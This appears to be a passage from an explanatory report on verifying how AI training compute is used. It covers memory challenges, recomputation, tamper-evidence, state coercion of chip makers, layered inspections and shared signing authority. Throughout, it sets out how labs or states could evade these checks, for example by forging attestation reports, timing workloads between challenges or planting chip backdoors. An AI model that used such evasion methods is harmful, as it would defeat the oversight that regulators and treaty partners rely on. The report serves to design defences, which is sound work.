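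A network tap copies the data passing between chips so the inspector can check whether it fits the declared work. This could reveal much more than a power reading, and Baker and colleagues think some versions could be added to existing machines. But nobody has yet shown how to use this traffic to establish that a cluster ran only what its owner declared, and the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chips.

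The traffic also contains the lab's secrets. A lab would reasonably refuse to let an inspector install a box that could copy its model and send it elsewhere. Both sides therefore need to examine the tap's design. The tap's recordings should also stay on site until they go into a machine that both sides control.

A meter on the site's internet connection is less intrusive, but an operator training a model across several sites can avoid notice by exchanging data infrequently. Ansari cites INTELLECT-1, a model trained across sites that exchanged data only about once every 38 minutes.

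### Random challenges

The memory test that Gloria Z suggests, mentioned earlier, works because reloading data into a GPU takes much longer than reading data already there.

The inspector sends a random number and asks for a result that depends on the whole contents of an H100's memory, in an order that the number determines. The H100 can read all 80 gigabytes of its memory in about 24 milliseconds, but reloading them over the ordinary link from the server, which carries about 64 gigabytes a second, would take 1.25 seconds. With a deadline of 0.1 seconds, the lab could have moved out at most about 6 gigabytes to make room for something else.

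The test relies on timing instead of a secret key in the chip, so stealing the key doesn't help the lab pass it. But another GPU with the same data could answer in place of the one being tested. The inspector can make this expensive by challenging every GPU at once, since the lab would then need a spare for each one it wanted to misuse.

The lab could also swap models between challenges, so the challenges have to come at unpredictable times. If it used its GPUs for something else for one hour a day, it would have about a 1.4 per cent chance of passing 100 randomly timed challenges. Gloria Z argues that such tests work best alongside other measures, because a cheating lab then has to keep the memory, the power use and the declared work consistent with one another.

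### Repeating the work on a trusted machine

Recomputation checks whether the lab did the work it declared. The inspector chooses some of that work and repeats it on a separate cluster that the lab can't alter without being noticed.

1. The lab keeps a record of each piece of work, including the model, the input and the output, and sends the inspector a hash of each record.
2. The inspector then chooses records at random. The lab can't rewrite them at this point, because the hashes would no longer match.
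3. The lab loads the chosen records into the trusted cluster, which checks them against the hashes.
4. The cluster repeats the work and compares the result with the record.

For training, the lab saves copies of the model's weights at intervals, and the cluster repeats the training between two copies. Ansari traces this idea to proof-of-learning, a method by Jia and colleagues. Shavit later adapted it for regulation and suggested a neutral cluster that both the developer and the inspector trust.

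The arithmetic is the same as for inspections. If 100 of 10,000 equal pieces of work have false records, repeating 300 pieces chosen at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 100. Repeating them takes 3 per cent of the original computing, so a lab with 10,000 busy accelerators would need a trusted cluster of about 300. A single inspector could check several labs with fewer accelerators by taking a smaller sample from each.

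Even when a lab reports its work honestly, a rerun may not match the record exactly. GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, and in training a small difference can grow with every step. The inspector has to allow some difference, but not so much that a false record would pass. A lab might also design code or data that passes a partial rerun while hiding something in the rest, and Baker and colleagues list detecting this as an open problem.

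Rerunning declared jobs can't reveal a job the lab never declared, but it can help by showing how much computing the declared jobs need. If a lab said a job had kept 1,000 GPUs busy for a day, and the rerun implied that 600 would have been enough, the inspector could ask what the other 400 were doing.

Gloria Z reports that researchers have tried related methods with a small model inside a processor's TEE, but that the methods still need to be tested with leading models in working data centres.

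### Is tamper-evidence enough for a company?

Seals and inspections reveal tampering after it has happened. Tamper-proofing tries to prevent it, or to make the chip useless if someone tampers with it, as the FlexHEG enclosure is meant to do. Tamper-evidence is usually the better choice for a commercial lab, because the company will still exist when an inspector finds a broken seal, with assets to lose, managers a court can question and customers who may leave.

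A fine has to be large enough to make up for the cases that inspectors miss. Suppose a hidden training run would be worth $500 million to the lab. With a 95 per cent chance of detection, a fine of about $530 million removes the expected gain. With a 26 per cent chance, as in the table's row for alterations that are hard to recognise, the fine would have to be about $1.9 billion. Better inspections and larger fines are therefore partial substitutes, but a very large fine is harder to impose when the evidence is ambiguous.

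Employees may provide evidence that no device can. Altering 100 machines would involve engineers, technicians and at least one manager. If 20 people knew about the changes, and each independently had a 5 per cent chance of reporting them within a year, the chance of at least one report would be 64 per cent. With five people, it would be 23 per cent.

A lab would choose its most loyal staff, so the real figures could be lower. Baker and colleagues likewise caution that the value of whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they stay. They still consider it relatively simple and ready to use, whereas they expect most technical methods to remain open to evasion until research advances. A regulator could start protecting and rewarding whistleblowers and interviewing staff separately this year, while engineers develop the meters.

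Ansari thinks commercial firms would mostly attack software and the logic of the checks rather than the hardware, and that protection against them only has to make cheating cost more than complying. This is probably right for most companies. But a leading AI lab has far more money and expertise than most, and may employ chip designers. The regulator should expect it to be capable of a physical attack, even if fines and the number of potential witnesses make one unlikely.

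Tamper-proofing every server would also burden honest labs. A faulty sensor could destroy a working machine, and repairs would require a safe way to open the enclosure. Tamper-proofing makes more sense for the meters and the trusted cluster, because they are few and their failure could mislead the inspector about the whole site.

Tamper-evidence doesn't help in time if the harm comes before the next check. An inspector who visits once a year might learn in December about a dangerous model that the lab trained in March and released in June. The time between checks therefore has to be shorter than the time it takes to complete a forbidden training run and use the model, or the regulator has to require a clean inspection before the lab may release the model.

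### Labs that design their own chips

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and trains its Gemini models on them. A company in this position can hold the maker's powers as well as the operator's and custodian's. It certifies the chips' keys, publishes the reference values, and can decide which keys and software versions to revoke.

With purchased chips, a lab that wants to falsify reports has to attack the machines it holds or get help from someone at the chip maker. A lab that controls the certifying key can forge reports without opening a server, as described earlier for a stolen key. It could also publish the hash of altered firmware as an approved reference value, or delay revoking a firmware version whose flaw is useful to it.

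To an outsider, the cryptography in a signed report from such a lab adds almost no independent evidence. The report is worth roughly as much as a signed letter from the lab's management, which has some value because a false letter may be fraud and the lab can't later deny having sent it.

The regulator can take over part of the lab's role by reviewing the source code and the build, then keeping its own list of approved software. This stops the lab from approving its own altered firmware, but not from forging reports.

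An outside certifier could send a representative to watch each chip generate its own key during manufacture. The representative would sign a second certificate, and a verifier would accept only chips with both, so the lab could no longer invent a device by itself. The chip's design might still contain a way to extract the key, and the lab's engineers would know about it. Comparing a scan of the finished chip with its published design could expose such a feature, but Baker and colleagues list that as another unsolved research problem.

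Few AI labs own a chip factory, so a lab that designs its own chips probably has them made by TSMC, Samsung or Intel, which dominate advanced chip manufacturing according to Ansari. The manufacturer knows how many chips it delivered, and the regulator can compare that number with the lab's inventory. This count replaces NVIDIA's sales records, and it comes from a company that gains little by helping to hide chips.

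Recomputation becomes more awkward because the lab may be the only source of the chips. Running the work on another maker's hardware would require different software and give slightly different results. The inspector could instead build the trusted cluster from chips chosen at random in the lab's own data centre, which makes it hard for the lab to supply rigged ones. Random choice wouldn't help if the lab had rigged every chip, so the inspector should also repeat a few small calculations on ordinary processors from another company.

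Power meters, seals and interviews work the same way no matter who designed the chip. A regulator with limited staff should spend more of its inspection time at labs that certify their own chips, and give those labs' signed reports less weight.

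## What changes when the owner is backed by a state?

A regulator checking a private lab can compare the lab's account with evidence from the chip maker, the electricity company and individual employees. If the lab's own government wants to hide something, it can order all of them to give the same false account.

The owner might be a ministry, the armed forces or a company working for either. The verifier would probably be another government, acting under an agreement between the two states. Baker and colleagues wrote their RAND working paper with such agreements in mind. They assume that chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users may all be working together against the verifier. Several of the computer security experts they interviewed said this differed from the threats they usually study.

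### What a state can order, steal or refuse

Governments can pressure companies in their territory. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. In 2016, a US court ordered Apple to write and sign software that would let the FBI into a locked iPhone. Apple resisted, and the government dropped the case after getting into the phone another way, so the case did not settle whether a court can force a company to use its signing key.

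A similar order to an AI chip maker could be much harder to notice. It could require the company to certify a key for a chip that doesn't exist, or to sign firmware that reports false measurements and publish its hash as an approved reference value. The resulting reports would pass every cryptographic check.

A government's orders have less force abroad. One country may design an AI chip, another may manufacture it and a third may install it. An inspector can therefore trust the factory's delivery count more when the factory is in a country that gains nothing from a false count.

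Intelligence services can reach foreign companies too, by stealing a certifying key or recruiting somebody who can use it. They might also try to influence a company's managers. In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as NVIDIA's chief executive after revelations about his private life. *Nvidia fallout casts a long shadow over Trump-Xi meeting in China* (Rogers, 2026) reports that American intelligence officials believe a businesswoman close to him was a Chinese asset, which Beijing denies. According to NDTV Profit's *Was It Really the Affair?*, the US attorney general said investigators had reached no conclusion about her role, and NVIDIA said it had no reason to believe its trade secrets were compromised. The unproven allegation concerns information and influence over chip sales, not NVIDIA's signing keys.

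A state can also avoid foreign chip makers by having its own companies design the chips. Baker and colleagues list Huawei among the designers that have built or announced a protected mode for AI chips.

Finally, a state can refuse to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues note that under the nuclear non-proliferation system, a state that refuses to cooperate can be presumed to be in violation, and an AI agreement could make refusal itself a violation. Someone would still have to respond to that violation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reports such cases mainly to the UN Security Council, where China, Russia and the United States each have a veto. The other party to an AI agreement could stop complying, impose sanctions or, at the extreme, attack the data centre. These responses would also hurt the state that took them, so its leaders would want strong evidence before acting.

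When the evidence is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first ask for clarification and then investigate the suspicious site more closely. If that fails, the verifier could ask for more intrusive access or demand that the owner switch off some machines during the investigation.

A company may also violate an agreement without its government's knowledge. Baker and colleagues propose that an agreement make the host government responsible for finding and reporting violations on its territory. If the government reported a violation before foreign inspectors found it, that would suggest the government wasn't involved. If the inspectors found it first, they would have reason to suspect the government as well as the company.

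### Each side fears the other's chips

The state doing the checking may control the company that made the owner's chips. A Chinese data centre with NVIDIA GPUs runs firmware signed by NVIDIA, an American company, so its owner has to consider whether the US government could order NVIDIA to add a way to spy on the machines or shut them down.

TRT World reports that China's main cybersecurity regulator questioned NVIDIA in 2025 about whether features such as location tracking could act as backdoors (hidden ways in) and give the United States access to secure systems. NVIDIA firmly denies this, but an outsider has no practical way to confirm that a chip with 80 billion transistors contains no hidden function. TRT World also describes NVIDIA's location feature as optional software that the customer installs, but a government worried about backdoors would worry most about unannounced functions.

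The United States has similar fears about Chinese chips. According to National Law Review, Congress worried that an adversary could add backdoors or malicious firmware during production. Section 5949 of the US defence act for 2023 forbids federal agencies to buy electronics containing semiconductors from the Chinese chip manufacturer SMIC or the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The ban can also cover any company that the Defense or Commerce Secretary finds to have ties to the government of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

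The ban is not yet in force. The council that writes federal purchasing rules proposed the detailed regulation on 17 February 2026, with comments open until 20 April and an effective date of December 2027. Agencies could keep equipment they acquired before 23 December 2027, and commercial products with no alternative source would be exempt for another year. A supplier would have to make a "reasonable inquiry" into where its chips came from, but it could rely on certificates from its own suppliers and wouldn't need an independent audit.

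Neither the questioning nor the ban shows that anyone found a backdoor. The American rule applies to a chip based on who made it, and doesn't require anyone to examine it. This can work for a buyer who has other suppliers, but an inspector who has to verify machines that a rival has already installed can't avoid the rival's chips.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues say the inspector has to confirm four things: that the owner did the work it declared, that this work obeyed the rules, that the declared data centres did no other large-scale work, and that there are no undeclared data centres. They then describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle confirm all four.

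| Layer | Does it depend on the owner's AI chips being honest? | Readiness, according to Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Yes | Some versions are common, but they are unlikely to resist a state |
| Network taps | No, but the taps need readable data and trusted chips to analyse it | Engineers still have to design or identify suitable taps, and the analysis is unsolved |
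| Power meters and other sensors, with recomputation | No, but recomputation needs a trusted cluster | Engineers still have to design or identify suitable sensors, and some analysis is unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | No | Relatively simple and ready to use |
| Interviews with staff | No | Relatively simple, with precedents |
| National intelligence | No | In use already, and may work without the owner's cooperation |

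All four parts of the job are necessary, so a state that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest one. If inspectors would detect a false declaration 95 per cent of the time but a hidden data centre only 30 per cent of the time, the state would build the hidden data centre, and the inspectors would have a 30 per cent chance of catching it.

Using several layers for the same part of the job makes detection more likely. If three layers each had a 50 per cent chance of detecting a hidden data centre, and their failures were unrelated, the chance that at least one would detect it would be 87.5 per cent. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", but a state can make them fail together. For example, the same security service could intimidate the staff and tamper with the meters. If the layers always succeeded or failed together, the chance of detection would be 50 per cent, the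 same as with a single layer.

One layer can also interfere with another. A TEE may encrypt the traffic between chips, making it unreadable to a network tap. Baker and colleagues suggest either giving the decryption key to chips that the owner supervises or keeping the protected mode off except during occasional tests.

Another problem is that a tap could keep only a sample of the traffic, because connections between servers can carry about 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Links between AI chips are faster still.

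On-chip security is the least likely to hold against a state. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's TEEs and roots of trust. A flaw in the hardware itself usually can't be patched, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

The layers that rely on people need little new technology, but they are vulnerable to intimidation. In the earlier example, there was a 64 per cent chance that at least one of 20 people who knew about a violation would report it within a year. If fear of the state cut each person's chance of reporting from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the chance of at least one report would fall to about 10 per cent.

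Large projects are harder to keep secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each of that many people had a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting a project, the chance of at least one report would be 76 per cent. A state would try to keep the secret within a small group, and automating AI research could make that group smaller.

Baker and colleagues propose a way to make reporting safer. An employee would read the project's official declaration on a computer, with representatives of both governments in the room but unable to see the screen. The inspectors would know the employee had seen the declaration, but the employee's own government couldn't tell which parts they had looked at. Every employee would then have regular private meetings with inspectors and the same opportunity to speak, so attending one wouldn't identify anyone as an informer.

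Baker and colleagues give no dates for when the technical layers might be ready. They found that most of the problems they list were receiving little or no work in early 2025. Funding was also small. They mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for FlexHEG, a design that puts a guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure, and an expected $2 million to $10 million more for hardware mechanisms in 2025.

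The layers are also meant only for large-scale work, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of advanced chips running for several months. Two thousand of the accelerators from the earlier examples, running at 40 per cent of full speed, would perform about $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations in three months. That is six times the limit in the strict treaty proposal discussed earlier, so a scheme could meet its designers' aims and still be unable to enforce that treaty.

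### Checking a chip that a rival designed

Most research on hardware security assumes that the designer is honest but the factory may not be. In verification between rival states, the inspector has to suspect both. The methods that Baker and colleagues list could be combined as follows.

1. The designer gives the inspector a description of the circuit, at least for the parts that handle security.
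2. The inspector chooses chips at random from the factory or from working data centres.
3. A laboratory removes each chip's layers one at a time and scans them with an electron microscope.
4. The inspector compares the scans with the layout that the designer says it sent to the factory. A difference suggests that the factory made something else.
5. The inspector works backwards from the layout to the circuit and compares it with the description from step 1. A difference suggests that the designer's description is false.
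6. Engineers search the description for backdoors. For small parts of the chip, they may be able to prove mathematically that the circuit does only what it should.

The chip industry already takes chips apart to investigate faults and patent disputes. Doing this well enough to rule out a backdoor planted by a hostile government is much harder, and Baker and colleagues count step 5 among the unsolved research problems.

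Scanning a chip layer by layer could also be slow, since a modern chip may have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues suggest stripping many copies at once, each down to a different layer. For a 100-layer chip, one complete scan would destroy 100 copies, worth $3 million at $30,000 each, and the laboratory would need several scans to remove errors. Scanning only the root of trust would be cheaper, but the inspector would also have to confirm that the rest of the chip uses it.

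The number of chips an inspector needs to examine depends on who added the backdoor. If the designer added it, every copy of the chip has it, so examining a few is enough, but the engineers may not recognise it because it also appears in the official description. If somebody altered a few chips at the factory, comparing them with the layout could reveal the change, but the inspector might have to destroy hundreds of chips to find an altered one.

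The chip's start-up firmware also needs a physical check. No earlier code measures the first code to run, so start-up code written to deceive could report whatever the designer wanted. The inspector may have to read the code directly from the memory of a dismantled chip.

Even a chip that passes inspection could start producing false reports after an update signed by its designer. Baker and colleagues suggest revoking the designer's key and giving the verifier authority to approve firmware. The owner would then fear the verifier's updates, so the two governments may need to approve each update jointly.

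An untrusted designer can also lie about a chip's speed. Suppose a state tells inspectors that its new accelerator performs $5 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second when it performs $10^{15}$. A site using these chips could finish its declared work in half the time and spend the other half on undeclared work, and its records of chip-hours would still look correct. Inspectors could catch a lie this large by running the same task on the new chip and on one whose speed they already know.

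Repeating declared work on a trusted cluster is harder when only the rival makes the chips, because a backdoor in those chips could affect the repeated work too. Baker and colleagues suggest having the owner convert its code to run on the inspector's own hardware. They think a finished model's outputs could match exactly if both sides used whole-number arithmetic and the same random seeds, grouping of requests and rounding rules. Whole-number addition avoids the rounding differences described earlier, unless a total grows too large for the chip to store. The inspector could also imitate the rival's chip in software. One of their interviewees estimated that this would take about 10,000 times as much computing as the original work, so repeating one second of a chip's work on comparable hardware would take almost three hours.

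### Reference values without the source code

If the inspector doesn't trust the rival's chip maker, it can't rely on the maker's reference values. It would prefer to examine the firmware and software and calculate the hashes itself, but the owner may refuse to reveal the code. Baker and colleagues briefly suggest that the two sides could create the values together by simulating a compliant boot inside a machine that protects both sides' secrets.

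1. Both sides examine the machine and a program that imitates the chip's start-up.
2. The owner loads its secret code. The inspector loads tests for the agreed rules, such as a test that the code records every job.
3. The machine runs the tests. If the code passes, the machine imitates the start-up and hashes each stage in order.
4. The machine gives both sides the hashes and the test result, then erases everything else.
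5. Inspectors later compare these hashes with signed reports from the owner's chips.

This resembles the pilot in which outside evaluators tested Google's model, except that it produces a list of approved hashes instead of a test score. The owner couldn't change the code later without changing the hashes, and the inspector wouldn't see the code.

Both governments have to trust the machine between them. Baker and colleagues suggest a trusted execution environment (TEE) as one option, but warn that it is secure only if the inspector has other reasons to trust the hardware and software beneath it. A TEE from the owner's chip maker would leave the inspector relying on hardware from the owner's side. A computer that both sides had guarded since its manufacture would be better, and it could be small because start-up code needs far less computing than training a model.

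The hashes also reveal a little, because if the inspector's intelligence service had stolen a copy of the code, it could hash the copy and find out whether the owner still used that version. More importantly, the tests can find only problems the inspector thought of, and every software update requires another session. Joint reference values therefore seem better suited to firmware that changes a few times a year than to AI software that changes every week.

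Even if the reference values were created honestly, a chip with a hidden backdoor could run different code and report the approved hash. The procedure is useful only after the checks on the chip's design and manufacture have given the inspector some confidence in the chip's reports.

### A lesson from nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspectors have had to work with equipment that one side or the other doesn't trust. For example, an inspector might measure the radiation from a sealed container to confirm that it holds a real warhead. A detailed measurement would reveal secrets about the warhead's design, so the instrument should show only a green or a red light. But an instrument supplied by the inspector may secretly store the full measurement, and one supplied by the host country may show green whatever is in the container. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such instruments from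 1996 to 2002 under the Trilateral Initiative.

One answer is to design the instrument jointly, keep it simple and build spares. Suppose the host builds 20 units. The inspector chooses ten at random to take home and dismantle, and the other ten go into use. The host won't let the inspector dismantle a unit that has measured a warhead, because its memory might contain secrets. It also won't take back a unit that the inspector has had unsupervised, because the inspector might have added a recorder. So the inspector learns about the units in use by examining spares that have never measured anything.

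If the host had rigged one unit, there would be a 50 per cent chance that the inspector didn't choose it. The chance of missing every rigged unit would fall to 24 per cent with two rigged units and to under 2 per cent with five. The inspector has to choose at random after the host has finished building, or the host could rig only the units meant for use. If the inspector builds the instruments instead, the host can make the same random choice and look for hidden recorders.

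This method would suit the power meters and network taps in an AI data centre. Baker and colleagues recommend that both sides use the same simple design, publish it and dismantle a random sample. The method would work much less well for accelerators, because an accelerator is far more complicated than a radiation detector and the accelerator's designer won't want to share the details with a rival.

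Dismantling a spare accelerator also reveals less about the ones in use. Unlike a simple instrument, which can have one fixed program, an accelerator runs whatever its owner loads, so two physically identical chips can behave differently. And the owner may have installed thousands of accelerators before the inspector arrived, so the inspector can't be sure the spares came from the same batch as the installed ones.

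### Foreign chips compared with domestic chips

In this example, the United States wants to check a state-backed data centre in China under an agreement. The table shows how each power changes if the owner replaces NVIDIA's chips with Chinese ones.

| Power | With NVIDIA chips | With Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring | NVIDIA's firmware takes the measurements, and China may fear hidden functions | A Chinese company's firmware takes them, and the United States may fear false results |
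| Signing | NVIDIA certifies the keys, but China holds the chips and may be able to extract keys | A Chinese company certifies the keys, and Beijing could order it to invent chips |
| Defining acceptable state | NVIDIA publishes the values for drivers and firmware | A Chinese company publishes them, unless the two sides create them jointly |
| Revoking | NVIDIA could make every machine fail its checks, perhaps under American pressure | A Chinese company could leave a useful flaw unrevoked |
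| Enforcing | Washington can block new chips and support | Washington has to use outside pressure, such as sanctions |

NVIDIA's chips give the United States better evidence, but that evidence may not convince anyone else. Whoever controls NVIDIA's certifying keys could forge a report that a Chinese machine had run a forbidden model. China would deny the report, and a third country could not tell from the signature who was lying.

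China would also want to check American data centres, where most of the advantages would disappear. An American lab would hold the NVIDIA chips, and an American company would have certified their keys. China would have reason to distrust both the custodian and the maker, so it would learn very little from a valid report. An agreement that relied on reports from NVIDIA chips in both countries would therefore give the United States more assurance than China. If each country used its own chips, they would be on more equal terms, but neither could rely much on the other's reports.

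Counting the chips is easier when they come from abroad, because the exporting country can demand sales records. But the records may be wrong. NDTV Profit cites a Bloomberg report that NVIDIA's tally for the US government understated sales to the Singapore company Megaspeed by about 50,000 chips. If 50,000 accelerators as fast as those in the earlier examples went missing, they could perform $10^{24}$ operations in less than six hours at full speed.

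For domestic chips, inspectors would need access to the factories. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026. Losing track of one in 1,000 would leave 572 unaccounted for. Even if each were a quarter as fast as the accelerators in the earlier examples, together they could perform $10^{24}$ operations in about 81 days at full speed.

American export policy also affects which chips a Chinese owner uses. The United States allows some sales of NVIDIA's H200 to China under licence, but when President Trump announced that he would permit them, analysts doubted that Chinese authorities would let companies buy the chips, according to TRT World. When an owner switches to domestic chips, NVIDIA loses control over that owner's machines. The US government may still prefer that to selling better chips to a rival, but it can't rely on NVIDIA to verify those machines.

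In an agreement between the two countries, each side would be safer assuming that it can't trust the other's chips. Signed reports could still reveal mistakes and give inspectors leads, but the main evidence would have to come from jointly designed meters, inspections, people and intelligence services.

### Has the US–China dialogue taken up verification?

There is no public sign that it has. The U.S. and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on advanced AI, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November.

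In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the work had begun. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, he described a direct channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. He also expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Shared testing methods would be useful in a future agreement, but exchanging them doesn't let either country check what the other has built.

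Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a system for reporting incidents, not comprehensive rules on AI. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree which incidents were serious enough to pass on. Domestic reporting could later help with verification, because a government that receives such reports would find it harder to claim it didn't know what a company was doing.

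Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed in November that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, as Bessent later told CNBC. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Without a text, inspectors would have no precise rule to check. Even with a text, chip reports would help little, because a chip can measure the software it loads but not whether the person who approved an attack had really considered it.

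## Can authority be divided so that no single party controls the scheme?

Rival governments have reasons to distrust each other's chips, and every chip maker has to obey some government. Both sides might still accept a shared scheme if nobody could use any of its powers alone.

A simple test is to suppose that one party has turned against the others. A party that holds a power counts as captured if it is dishonest or has been hacked, bribed or coerced.

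### What one captured holder could do

| Power | What a captured holder could do | Matching safeguard | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring | Report approved software while another program runs | Roots of trust from different makers that must agree | On paper for AI chips |
| Signing | Certify keys for chips that don't exist | Several independent lists of genuine chips' keys | NVIDIA supplies its own list; independent lists are on paper |
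| Defining acceptable state | Approve bad software, perhaps for just one target | Several approvers, reproducible builds and public logs | Logs are in commercial use; fully reproducible builds are uncommon |
| Revoking | Hide a flaw, or revoke a rival's machines | One party can suspend; several must agree to revoke | On paper |
| Enforcing | Shut down a rival's machines, or license a friend's | Licences that several parties sign | On paper |

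The power to revoke is hard to divide because its holder can do harm either by acting or by doing nothing. Requiring several parties to agree makes it harder to revoke a rival's machines without cause, but it also lets a few reluctant parties block the revocation of a flawed software version. A compromise would let any one party suspend a version for, say, three days, but require several signatures to revoke it permanently. The scheme would also have to limit how often each party could suspend versions, or one government could keep a rival's machines idle with repeated suspensions.

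### How several parties share a signature

The simplest method is to require $k$ signatures from a list of $n$ authorised parties. Petrie and Aarne set out a short program for doing this in FlexHEG's guarantee processor, the separate chip that checks and enforces the rules.

1. The processor hashes the proposed update.
2. It takes the first signature and checks that the signer is on the list and that it hasn't already counted a signature from that party.
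3. It checks the signature against the party's public key. If the signature is valid, it adds one to the count.
4. It does the same with the other signatures and accepts the update when the count reaches $k$.

Without the second check in step 2, one party could sign three times and be counted as three parties. *Governable AI* (2025) proposes a similar rule, which it compares to a vote in parliament, for a system that enforces limits on AI. Each signer's private key stays inside a chip on a USB device. The signed rules can then be sent over an insecure connection.

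A threshold signature achieves the same result with a single key that nobody holds. The usual method relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola. Suppose the secret is 7. Somebody picks a parabola with height 7 at position 0, such as $7 + 2x + x^2$, and gives five signers its heights at positions 1 to 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. The first three signers can pool their numbers and work backwards. Their heights rise by 5 and then 7, so the rise before that was 3, and the secret is 10 minus 3, or 7. Two signers can't work it out, because parabolas through their two points can have any height at position 0.

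Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that hides the pattern. Each signer uses its share to produce part of a signature, and the parts combine into one ordinary signature, so the signers never pool their shares. They can also create the shares jointly, so no single party ever sees the whole key. Companies that store cryptocurrency already sell products that work this way.

Counting separate signatures shows who approved an update, which helps if the update later causes harm. A threshold signature normally hides who signed, but the chip needs only one public key and one signature check. That would suit embedded off-switches, because their small circuits have little room for five checks. Members can also replace their shares without changing the public key in the chip, but if enough former members kept their old shares, they could still sign together.

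### Three of five, or all five?

Suppose there are five signers, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being captured, independently of the others. Under a three-of-five rule, an attacker needs at least three of them. The chance of that is

$$10(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + 5(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 \approx 0.9\ \text{per cent}.$$

If all five have to sign, the chance falls to $(0.1)^5$, or 0.001 per cent. But signers can also refuse or fail to reply. If each independently does so for 10 per cent of requests, all five sign only $0.9^5$, or 59 per cent, of them, and the other 41 per cent fail.

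| Signatures required | Chance that an attacker can approve something | Chance that refusals block a request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

A three-of-five rule looks like a good compromise for a single decision, but a licence that expires faces the same small risk of being blocked at every renewal. If the signers renewed licences weekly and decided afresh each time, a three-of-five rule would have about a 36 per cent chance of blocking at least one renewal in a year. A five-of-five rule would have an 88 per cent chance of blocking at least one within four weeks.

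If licences expire, the number of signatures required to renew them also determines who can shut the machines down. If all five governments must sign, any one of them can force a shutdown by refusing. If only one must sign, a shutdown requires all five to refuse, but any captured signer can license a forbidden training run. A government will therefore want a low number if it mainly fears that a rival could shut down its machines, and a high number if it mainly fears secret training.

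These figures assume that the signers are independent, but allied governments are not. They often share intelligence, buy the same security equipment and rely on the same powerful partner. An attacker who captures one may capture the others too, and a dispute that makes one refuse to sign may make them all refuse. If three of the five signers always acted together, and an attacker had a 10 per cent chance of capturing that group, a three-of-five rule would fail 10 per cent of the time, as often as a single signer with the same risk of capture.

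A better rule would require a signature from each rival bloc. Suppose the other two signers also always acted together. An attacker would then need to capture both blocs, and the chance of that would be 1 per cent. But either bloc could stop a request, so if each refused 10 per cent of requests, as before, 19 per cent would fail. Rival governments would probably refuse more often, because some of their refusals would be bargaining tactics.

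### Two roots of trust on one board

Shared signatures control what a chip is allowed to run, but they don't stop a chip's own root of trust from reporting false measurements. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests fitting two security processors to each device, one from each of two rival blocs. Both would follow the same specification and receive the same inputs. The device would lock down if their outputs differed, so a hidden function in one processor would be useless unless the other had it too. Countries outside the two blocs could also trust the device if they believed the blocs weren't colluding.

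The second processor has to check the same thing as the first. The Intel and NVIDIA chips in the earlier example check different things, so neither can expose a false report from the other.

A device that needs two processors to agree is easy to sabotage, since either processor can stop it by giving a wrong answer. The 2024 report by Petrie and colleagues considers using three processors from different manufacturers and accepting any answer that two of them give. If each processor had an independent 10 per cent chance of being captured, an attacker could forge the answer of a two-processor device 1 per cent of the time and stop the device 19 per cent of the time. With three processors and a majority vote, both figures would be about 3 per cent.

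Electronics makers already run the same instructions on several processors to catch faults in safety equipment. Guarding against a rival state is harder, because the state would try to avoid detection. Whoever controls the part that compares the processors' outputs also controls the device, so that part would need a tamper-proof enclosure that both blocs trusted. One option is to put one bloc's enclosure inside the other's, so that an intruder would have to get through both.

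Each bloc could also build the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would have an incentive to make them hard to open. This wouldn't work for the processors inside, because a bloc could hide a flaw in the licence check and later use it to restrict its rival's machines. Duplicating the security hardware would also raise its cost, perhaps from 5 per cent to 10 per cent of the AI chip's cost, though the proposal's figures are only illustrative.

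### Several verifiers that must agree

The relying party can protect itself against a captured verifier by requiring signed results from two or three verifiers. It could do much of this with existing software, but the verifiers have to be independent in practice. If they all run the same checking program, they will all make the same mistakes. TrustMee, the design by Sadri Sinaki and colleagues, would let the relying party detect a shared program, since its results identify the program used.

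Different programs can still depend on the same certificates. If NVIDIA certified a key for a chip that didn't exist, every verifier that relied on NVIDIA's root would accept it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party that monitors the manufacture of FlexHEG devices should publish its own table of the devices' public keys, so that anyone could compare the tables. A key that appeared only in the manufacturer's table would suggest that the chip didn't exist or that the monitors had missed it.

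### Builds and logs that anyone can check

Requiring several approvers doesn't help much if they all approve a hash that one company gave them. Suppose five governments review the source code of a new firmware version. The company then builds the program with a backdoor added and sends them its hash, which all five sign without knowing about the backdoor.

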